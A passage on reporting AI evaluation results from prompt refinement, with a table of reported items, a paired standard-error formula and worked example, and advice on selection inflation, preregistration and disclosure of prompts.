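| Item | What the office reports |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | Full text; 124 of 200 test emails right (62%) |
| Refined prompt | Full text; 142 of 200 right (71%) |
| Change on the test | 40 emails fixed and 22 broken; a gain of 9 points, 95% interval 1 to 17 |
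| Refiner | Its name and version; it read the seed prompt and the office's repair policy |
| Search | 20 candidates on 50 validation emails, or 1,000 rollouts |
| Winner's validation score | 39 of 50 right (78%) |
| Set-up | Target model's version, reasoning setting, token limit, harness and scoring program |
| Use of the test set | One run of each prompt, both on the same day |

The numbers of fixed and broken emails matter because the precision of the gain depends on them. The separate 95% intervals are about 55% to 69% for the default prompt and 65% to 77% for the refined one. They overlap, and a reader might conclude that the gain could be luck. But both prompts faced the same emails, so the office can calculate the interval for the gain directly. With $b$ emails fixed, $c$ broken and $n$ tested, the standard error is approximately

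$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The refined prompt fixed 40 emails and broke 22, so the standard error is 3.9 points, which gives the interval in the table. If it had fixed 18 emails and broken none, the gain would still be 9 points, but the interval would narrow to between 5 and 13 points.

Readers can estimate selection inflation from the number of candidates and the validation score. The description of the refiner shows whose knowledge the prompt might contain, and the prompt's full text lets others check for leaked answers or rules fitted to the scoring program. Tests of agents need more detail. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluation, lists agent reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent works) as additional considerations, and refers evaluators to protocols including METR's.

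Evaluators can also commit to a default prompt, a budget and an analysis before they see any results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for this kind of preregistration. Plans can still change after preregistration. Starace, for example, had planned to run the models with reasoning on but switched it off to control costs. Starace listed the change, so readers know that the scores may not apply to the same models with reasoning.

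A prompt is harder to publish when it brings out a dangerous ability or reveals secret test items. The developer can then publish everything else and let an outside evaluator read the prompt and rerun the test.
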